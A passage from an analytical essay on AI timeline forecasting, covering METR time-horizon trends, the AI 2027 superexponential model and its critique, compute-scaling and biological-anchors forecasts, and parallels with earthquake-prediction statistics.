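Ge and his co-authors had a second model that has lasted longer. It treats the horizon as the product of two factors, the ability of the basic language model and the gain from training it to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. In this model, the basic ability passed its inflection in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They also proved that the product of several S-curves spaced out in time keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens. In this view, the steady exponential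 is a series of separate breakthroughs, and anyone who extends it is assuming that more will come.

This model stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November 2026 update found capabilities still improving rapidly, which counts against an early plateau, though an S-curve takes a while to flatten after its inflection. Even if METR's plot did flatten, that would be weak evidence of a plateau if the tasks had become too easy for the newest systems. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not offer either model as a firm forecast. They acknowledged that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them, that their two-part model had more adjustable numbers than METR's line, and that comparing errors between the models was unfair.

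### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The scenario came with a simulation of when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the simulation's two methods extended METR's trend, starting from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and a METR researcher who helped with the estimates chose a month and a half. The forecasters gave superexponential and exponential growth probabilities of about 45 per cent each, and slowing growth 10 per cent.

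In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes d and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, then n doublings take

d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only d/(1 − r). With d = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, that is 45 months. A simulation that begins in April 2025 reaches an infinite horizon at the start of 2029, even with no help from AI in research. If T is this total time and H₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after t months is

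h = H₀ × (T / (T − t))^k, with k = ln 2 / ln(1/r)

For r = 0.9, k is about 6.6. The horizon depends on a power of the time remaining, so it shoots up as t approaches T.

The choice of milestone matters much less on a superexponential curve than on an exponential one. A horizon of ten working years is 80 times as long as one of a month and a half. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, the exponential curve reaches the shorter milestone in 45 months and the longer one in 73, a gap of 28 months. The superexponential curve reaches them in 29 and 37 months, a gap of 8 months.

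The AI Futures Project justified the curve by arguing that people handle long projects with general skills, such as planning, memory and breaking work into parts. An AI system that learned these skills could apply them to projects of any length. Going from one second to one day would therefore require more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both multiply the length by roughly 100,000. The project also argued that an AI system better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon, because it would not fail at any task length. In April 2025 it already had doubts about this second argument, because METR counts absolute success and even people fail more often on longer tasks.

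### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized the model's structure and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal pointed out that the 45 months do not depend on the starting horizon. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds almost 36 doublings, but the curve still reaches infinity on the same date. A Reddit user had tried this in the simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

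The date depends heavily on r, which the original model fixed at 0.9 in every run. If r were 0.85, infinitely many doublings would take 30 months, and if it were 0.95 they would take 90. The simulation varied the first doubling time, with an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9 months, but not r, which determines the shape of the curve. It also fixed the starting horizon, despite the wide error bars in METR's graph.

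The model also fitted past data poorly. Besides shrinking doubling times, it assumed that AI tools speed up AI research by a factor that rises as the systems improve. titotal applied this assumption to past years and found that it implied research was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent. With the speed-up included, the typical superexponential curve also did not match METR's measurements.

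The simulation's second method was supposed to use a logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters guessed that the curve's ceiling was a third above the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, it came out below the best human score, and AI systems were already close to it. titotal did not believe this result, but it shows that the early part of an S-curve reveals little about its ceiling. The code actually used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the fitted curve.

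titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They were about equally close to the data, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves of different shapes, each with a plausible story behind it, put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from under a year away to never.

### The reply and the revised model

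Lifland and his co-authors replied in detail in late 2025, after paying titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that many curves fit the past data, but argued that people who have to plan around AI will use some forecast anyway, and that a flawed model plus judgment is better than judgment alone.

They rejected the complaint about the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not the calendar. A system starting at 7.5 minutes would need five months to reach 15 minutes, because that doubling comes one step earlier in the series. Every date after that, including the one when the horizon becomes infinite, would be five months later. This answers the objection in principle, but a user who changed only the starting horizon in the published simulation would still have got the wrong result.

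The poor match with the past was partly due to a bug. The simulation interpolated the whole research multiplier when it should have interpolated only the part above one. Halfway between today's 1.1 and the 8.5 that Lifland expected from a superhuman coder, this gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Run backwards, the simulation also took the multiplier below one, as if early AI tools had slowed research down. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic and a few the forecasters made on their own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

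With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched the past much better. The authors admitted that this was largely luck, since they had not checked before publishing. The match is also weak evidence for the curve, because a constant doubling time of seven months fits about as well. Extended back from 15 minutes in February 2025 to GPT-3 in May 2020, the superexponential curve gives about four seconds and constant doubling gives about three, both close to the two seconds that METR measured. After February 2025, the superexponential curve reaches infinity within four years, while constant doubling takes more than nine years to reach ten working years.

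The authors had already revised the model once, in an update published in June 2025 that added uncertainty to r. In December they replaced it with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it predicts a smaller research speed-up before that point. They kept the superexponential curve, and thought in hindsight that they should have given it more than 45 per cent. Their median for r is now 0.92.

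METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this number alone could still move the revised model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The revised model has 33 parameters, while METR's simpler one has eight.

### Accelerating earthquakes

Seismologists have fitted a similar curve to earthquakes. In the accelerating moment release hypothesis, small and moderate earthquakes over a wide region release energy faster and faster before a large one. To test for this, researchers take the square root of each earthquake's energy, so that the largest do not swamp the rest, and add the results up over time. They then fit

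A + B(t_f − t)^m

where t_f is the time of the large earthquake, B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1. The curve gets steeper as t approaches t_f, and its slope becomes infinite at t_f. The formula for the AI 2027 horizon is also a power of the time remaining, but there the horizon itself becomes infinite.

In *Predictive modeling of the seismic cycle* (1993), Bufe and Varnes applied this method to the San Francisco Bay region. They calculated that it should have been able to predict the time of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake to within two years and its magnitude to within half a unit, but not its location. They estimated the full cycle at 269 years, give or take 50, and forecast that the region was entering 20 to 50 years without earthquakes above magnitude 6. The Loma Prieta calculation was made after the earthquake, so only the forecast of quiet was a prospective test. The region's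 largest earthquake in the next two decades, at South Napa in 2014, had a magnitude of 6.0, right at the forecast's limit.

In 1998 David Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a standard test. They fitted both the accelerating curve and a straight line to the activity before an earthquake, then divided the curve's error by the line's. They counted a ratio, C, of 0.7 or less as acceleration. The records for all eight Californian earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more since 1950 met this threshold. They calculated that a random record had a 50 per cent chance of meeting it, so the chance of eight in a row was 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent.

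However, they had adjusted the circle around each earthquake to make C as low as possible, and had apparently chosen the starting date the same way. Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, repeated this search with fixed rules. They tried every radius from 20 to 1,000 kilometres in steps of 20, and every starting year from 1950 to the year before the earthquake. For the 1992 Landers earthquake, that makes 2,100 combinations.

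They first used the same freedom to look for the opposite pattern, a slowdown before the earthquake, and found one before all eight earthquakes. Seismic activity was low from 1956 to 1968, before the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. A record that starts in 1967 shows activity speeding up, while one that starts in 1950 shows it slowing down. It is implausible that activity was really doing both.

Next they made artificial records in which no acceleration had been built in, and put them through exactly the same search as the real record of 42 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in California and Nevada. They used four kinds of artificial record:

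- earthquakes at random times and places
- earthquakes at the real places but random times
- two kinds with realistic aftershocks, which cluster in time and space

The search found many accelerations in all four kinds of comparison record. The real record had significantly more than the two kinds without clustering, at above 95 per cent confidence, but not significantly more than the two kinds with it. The apparent acceleration therefore came from the search for the best circle and starting year, and from the ordinary tendency of earthquakes to trigger others. When a small earthquake sets off a larger one, the activity before the larger one looks like a build-up.

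Hardebeck and colleagues also explained why the 0.4 per cent figure was wrong. Bowman and his colleagues had searched their random records less thoroughly than the real one, and had treated the eight earthquakes as independent even though the same smaller earthquakes could count towards several of them.

Supporters of the hypothesis had a physical explanation. Mignan, Bowman and King (2006), in *An Observational Test of the Origin of Accelerating Moment Release*, describe a model in which the whole region becomes stressed late in the cycle and starts to release some of the strain in smaller earthquakes. If so, the acceleration should be clearest where stress is increasing. Hardebeck and colleagues checked this for nine earthquakes. Limiting the data to those places strengthened the signal for three earthquakes, weakened it for five and left it unchanged for one.

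Some seismologists still think large earthquakes could have detectable precursors. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, argue that the largest earthquakes may arise from different mechanisms than small ones, rather than being small ones that kept growing. This is a reason to keep looking for precursors, but it does not make the 1998 result valid.

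### Checking the cause of acceleration

Forecasters of AI timelines have much of the same freedom. They can choose the first year, the success rate, the systems to include, the scale for measuring errors and the formula for the curve. With different choices, analysts have found both acceleration and levelling-off in METR's data, as happened with the Californian record. Hardebeck's method would suit these data too. A researcher could simulate many records with a constant doubling time and METR's measurement errors, let an analyst choose the starting year and the curve for each, and count how often an apparent acceleration is as strong as the one in the real data.

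The parallel fails in one important way, because researchers can measure a proposed cause of acceleration in AI without looking at the trend. If AI systems speed up AI research, companies can compare how fast the work goes with and without them. When titotal tested the research multiplier, the forecasters could compare the speed-up since 2022 that the model implied with their own estimate, and the mismatch led them to the bug. A curve fitted to time horizons alone can't be checked this way.

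This covers only part of the acceleration in the AI 2027 model. The model also shortened each doubling by 10 per cent, on top of the research speed-up, based on the argument that long tasks share general skills. Lifland tested the size of this shortening mainly against his own sense of how coding projects differ, and judged that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

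Nguyen and Fithian's curve of difficulty against human time allows a more direct check. If each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the last, the curve should flatten steadily. It is close to straight apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so the longer tasks measured so far don't show this pattern. But Lifland expected the effect to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, and tasks in version 1.1 stop at 30 hours.

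The revised model also measures the steps between doublings in effective compute instead of months, and the step shrinks by the factor r each time. Even if r is right, the date of the milestone still depends on how fast effective compute grows.

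## Extrapolating compute

Many AI timeline forecasts measure progress by effective compute instead of calendar time. The forecaster estimates how much computing power a milestone needs, then works out when companies will be able to afford it. Compute is counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOPs.

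### What a scaling law states

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p over its predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This is the likelihood score from the seismic gap tests with its sign reversed, so a lower loss is better.

A scaling law states that the loss falls as a power of the compute. The best-known version is the Chinchilla formula, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

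L = L₀ + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model, D is the amount of training text, and a and b are constants. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If a company splits its compute optimally between model size and training text, the loss above L₀ is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30 per cent of the remaining loss above L₀.

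The evidence for this regularity is strong partly because testing it takes little compute. A laboratory can train dozens of small models, fit the curve and check it on a larger one. In 2023 OpenAI reported predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance, including its loss, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute.

But the law predicts an average over billions of words, and a particular ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability on the whole task, and the loss curve doesn't show when it will appear.

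More compute can also fail to produce a clear lead. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. That does not refute the scaling law. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, distinguishes two ways the law could fail. It would be false if the loss started to depend on compute in a different way, but it could also stay true and stop being useful, for instance because text ran out.

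### How fast compute is growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, and multiplying the two gives roughly the same fivefold growth.

The figure describes the past better than the present, because companies have published little about their closed models since early 2025. Spending is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

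Companies have increased training compute partly by lengthening their training runs, about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worth the wait. Leading systems should reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies add chips faster.

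### Money, power and chips

The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies started from 20 per cent and kept up that difference in growth rates, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

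After that they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Chips get cheaper each year, but keeping up fourfold growth would still require the industry to more than double its investment annually. Epoch AI expects this investment to be around $1 trillion in 2027, nearly 1 per cent of world output. Three doublings would take it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI sped up the economy dramatically.

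Borrowing does not seem to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic's suppliers Broadcom and Google made most of this borrowing possible by promising to cover part of the lenders' losses. Lenders also lent $4.5 billion without such a promise, but at 8.5 per cent interest instead of 5.75. They had good reason for optimism, since Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, so the case is little evidence of what they would do if revenue stopped growing. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050.

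Forecasters disagree more about power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest data centres now draw nearly one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the highest draw has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a single site would reach 4 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 16 in spring 2030. But the consultancy Gartner warns that access to power could become the limit by 2030 (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*). Many places also have local bans on construction (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*).

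Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect the world to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. They sell data to the industry, and one investor estimated about half as much. Ontiveros and colleagues think the main shortage could move to memory and processor chips in 2027 or 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic about chip supply. It estimates that production could support a training run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, while the current trend needs one 10,000 times as large. It treats investment as more uncertain.

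Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute can continue until 2030, though a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could interrupt it. A forecast of a milestone in 2028 therefore depends much less on these limits than a forecast of one in 2035.

### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known compute forecast. She wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To get a date, she estimated the compute needed to train it and forecast when somebody could afford that much.

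Nobody knew the requirement, so she took several reference points, or anchors, from biology. Scott Alexander, a blogger, explains the conversion for one of them in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The anchor is a model that does as much computing per second as a human brain. At about 10 FLOPs per parameter, it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Cotra used scaling laws to estimate that training it would take

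H × 10³⁰ FLOPs

where H is the number of seconds the system has to wait to learn whether its actions worked. Cotra called this the horizon, but it is a different quantity from METR's time horizon. A horizon of one second gives 10³⁰ FLOPs, one hour gives 3.6 × 10³³, and one year gives about 3 × 10³⁷. Another anchor was all the computing that animal brains did in the course of evolution. Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average.

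The last step is a division. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOPs, which is 10¹² times what GPT-3 needed. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, closing the gap takes

12 / log₁₀ g

years. For 3.6-fold growth, which is what Cotra expected, that is 22 years from 2020. Her full model, which spread its probability over many requirements, gave a median in the early 2050s.

### Which number was wrong

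Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses John Crox's comparison of the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's later measurements. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the model. With the measured rate, the division above gives 12 years instead of 22.

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
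| Computing power | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 in the table is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error is in the row for algorithms. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, and most of the remaining error came from leaving out longer training runs.

She had taken the rate for algorithms mainly from one study of image recognition. The best program in 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a program from 2012, to match its performance. That is a halving every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She then lowered the figure, because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at transformative AI. The study was a bigger source of error than this adjustment, since using 1.7 unchanged would only have cut the 22 years to 18, still well above 12. Alexander explains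 that later research found progress up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains.

Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", an admission the blogger nostalgebraist picked out in a critique at the time. She had spent less time on these trends than on any other main part of the model. The model nevertheless used one fixed rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range, so its results understated the uncertainty. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

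Alexander also found that the strange anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely moved the median. But the compute requirement still matters. Going from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon adds 7.5 powers of ten to it, which takes 13 years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and seven at 10.7-fold. The average landed near the middle of this range, but nobody can tell yet whether that is right.

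The researcher Tom Davidson had extended the model to include AI speeding up its own research. Crox put the measured rates into this later version and got a date of 2030. Alexander noted that this matched common expectations in 2026, but agreement with other forecasts is much weaker evidence than an outcome. Epoch AI's measurements showed that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but only the arrival of transformative AI could show whether 2030 is right.

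### If compute slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected the two clocks. They assumed that the time horizon h depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. The rate at which algorithms improve then depends on E, the compute that companies spend on experiments:

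dA/dt ∝ A^(1−m) × E^k

The exponent m allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if A^m grows exactly as fast as E^k. The growth rate of A therefore settles at k/m times the growth rate of E. If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, with exponent γ, and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, then

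growth rate of h = γ × (1 + k/m) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 and took k/m = 0.95 from earlier work. With these values, fourfold growth in compute a year gives 3.4-fold growth in horizons, the same as METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon's doubling time would rise from about seven months to nearly 14.

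Whitfill and colleagues tested one link in this chain, the power law between compute and horizon. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes trained by nearly the same method, so compute is the main thing that varies within each family. They plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of the compute and fitted lines with a shared slope, which explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups.

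But the points levelled off at the top. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest model had too little for its size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the 91 per cent to 95, but some levelling remained. The horizons were also rough estimates. The researchers inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does, and they did not consider the check decisive.

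The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, it arrives seven years later than the plain trend implies. Longer horizons are delayed more, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies, instead of two.

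The model assumes that only compute drives research, so AI systems in it cannot set off a self-reinforcing burst of better algorithms without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. When they added human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year, the result changed little. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They did not model AI systems doing the research.

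They also used the trend to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3.0 in Alexander's review. The 95 per cent interval ran from about twofold to 37-fold. Cotra's figure of 1.3, which made her forecast wrong, is below that range, but the true rate is still poorly known.

### The speed-up from reinforcement learning

The model holds only if horizons and compute keep growing in the same proportion, and since 2024 they have not. If seven-month doublings had continued after o3, the leading horizon would have been about five hours in February 2026 instead of about 12. *METR Time Horizons* points out that companies made this extra progress without increasing their compute any faster than before.

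Reinforcement learning could explain this, because companies began with so little of it that they could multiply it by ten twice while it remained a small part of total costs. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace for only one or two more years. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord analysed OpenAI's reasoning models and concluded that further gains will be expensive. He found that letting a model think for 100 times as long improves its results about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He expects most future gains from this kind of training to come from longer thinking, which companies must pay for every time somebody uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching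 any fixed level of ability falls fast.

If Ord is right, the speed-up is a one-off gain. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would make horizons about ten times as long as seven-month doublings would have, putting AI systems two years ahead of the old trend. Growth would then return to the old rate, and a compute slowdown would delay milestones much as Whitfill and colleagues calculated, but from a higher starting point.

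The slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An average over two years could hide a recent change, and the longer of the two limits the companies gave does not expire until early 2027.

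### A steady input without a date

Plate motion is the closest thing in seismology to the growth of compute. Satellite positioning measures it to within a few millimetres a year or better, and the speeds mostly agree with averages over the past few million years, which geologists infer from the magnetism of the sea floor. Plate motion is far steadier than any AI trend, but seismologists have never been able to use it to reliably predict the date of an earthquake.

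A fully locked stretch of plate boundary 500 kilometres long and 100 kilometres wide stores 1.6 × 10²⁰ newton metres of seismic moment each year if the plates move 8 centimetres a year and the rock has a stiffness of 4 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre. By the magnitude formula, that is enough for a magnitude 8 earthquake every seven years or a magnitude 9 every 220 years. If half the motion happens as silent creep, the intervals double. A forecaster cannot tell from plate speed alone which of these will happen. Around Parkfield, a single pair of plates produces creep, magnitude 6 earthquakes and a locked fault on neighbouring stretches.

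Companies also divide compute unevenly between training new models, running experiments and serving users. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training gets only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. A change in the split can alter progress even if total compute grows steadily, as the move into reinforcement learning since 2024 seems to have done.

Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well, but misjudged how much more each FLOP would achieve as algorithms improved. Nishenko made a similar error in the Fox Islands and elsewhere around the Pacific, where he knew the plate speeds well but assumed that nearly all the motion would be released in earthquakes of one size. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs with "genuine predictive signal", but they want independent researchers to stress-test the models used to convert those trends into dates.

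AI progress is easier to forecast than earthquakes in one way and harder in another. A locked fault gives little sign of how close it is to breaking, while researchers can test each new AI model to see what the latest increase in compute achieved. But plate motion will continue at about the same speed for the next century, whereas the growth of compute depends on investors and could slow within a few years.

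## From a point on the trend to an AI milestone

A forecaster who knew exactly how fast AI capability will grow would still have to decide how much capability the milestone requires. Extending METR's trend line shows when AI systems should complete month-long or year-long tasks half the time, but it doesn't show what task length they must reach before a company could do without its programmers.

### The horizon an Automated Coder needs

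The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the first version of the AI Futures Model, the forecasters chose the time horizon at 80 per cent success that such a system would need. They then estimated how much effective compute the company would need to reach that horizon, and when it would have that much.

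Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had put the required time horizon at three years. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The model's 50 per cent horizon was about 12 hours, less than a hundredth of even the lower requirement, so he could not confirm by measurement that one year was enough.

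Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.58 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months. His median date moved about a year and a half earlier in the same update, so by this arithmetic the lower requirement accounts for about a third of the shift.

Opus 4.6 led to an earlier forecast date in two ways. Its long horizon helped persuade the forecasters that horizons were doubling faster, and its quality persuaded Kokotajlo that the milestone required a shorter horizon than he had thought. These can be separate pieces of evidence, because a system may be more useful than its horizon suggests. But if Kokotajlo was impressed mainly because Opus 4.6 could do long tasks, he counted the same evidence twice.

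As in the AI 2027 model, the requirement matters less if growth is superexponential. The table starts from an invented 80 per cent horizon of one hour and a first doubling time of four months. In the last column, each doubling takes 8 per cent less time than the one before, which roughly matches Lifland's median for the revised model.

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 8% shorter |
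|---|---|---|
| One working month | 30 months | 23 months |
| One working year | 44 months | 30 months |
| Three working years | 50 months | 32 months |
| 125 working years | 72 months | 39 months |
| No finite horizon | never | 50 months |

On the superexponential curve, lowering the threshold from three years to one brings the milestone forward by only about two and a half months, and the curve reaches even 125 years just nine months after it reaches one year.

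The last row is there because the forecasters consider it possible. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. METR's original tasks came with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. Engineers also have to interpret vague requests and notice when a request is a bad idea. A system might complete very long, well-specified tasks without being able to do this, and the company would then want to keep its engineers however long the horizon grew.

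### Measuring the speed-up instead

In the same August 2026 update, the forecasters added two other ways of setting the requirement. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the extra speed, uplift minus one. If the uplift is U₀ now and has to reach U, and the extra speed doubles every D months, the wait is

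D × log₂[(U − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The figure of 20 is also partly a judgment. The full model gives 32 in the median case, but the forecasters lowered it because the model doesn't allow for using AI systems on coding tasks that they do less efficiently than people. The choice makes little difference to the date, as the table shows for three values of today's uplift, all with a five-month doubling time.

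| Uplift today | Source | Wait for an uplift of 20 | Wait for an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 months | 36 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | 25 months |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | 17 months |

Choosing 32 instead of 20 adds about three and a half months in every row, while the date varies by 20 months depending on the estimate of today's uplift. The choice of requirement matters less under the new method, but the forecasters now depend on today's uplift, which is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

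The METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their own uplift. In successive surveys, their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed (uplift minus one) therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because one of Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months also reflects the views of researchers who think the growth is slower.

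If employees always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, the growth rate is still right but the starting point is wrong. A uniform error in METR's human times likewise leaves the slope unchanged. If employees report an uplift of 4 when the true uplift is 2, they overstate the extra speed threefold, which moves the milestone by eight months at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

An experiment can measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on people's own estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers a single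 task with an easily measured result, and it does not compare either group with people working without AI. But repeating it with each new model would show how fast the uplift is growing.

The third method uses AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate a threefold error in the revenue required for the milestone moves the forecast date by less than six months. Revenue can be measured far more precisely than uplift, but customers pay for much besides coding, and the forecaster still has to judge how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

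All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised and somewhat encouraged the forecasters. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the three requirements without seeing one another's dates.

### A scale without equal steps

Gregory Lewis objects to the measures themselves. In the forum post *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that questions such as whether AI is accelerating need a scale on which every step represents the same amount of capability, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call that person 50 per cent better.

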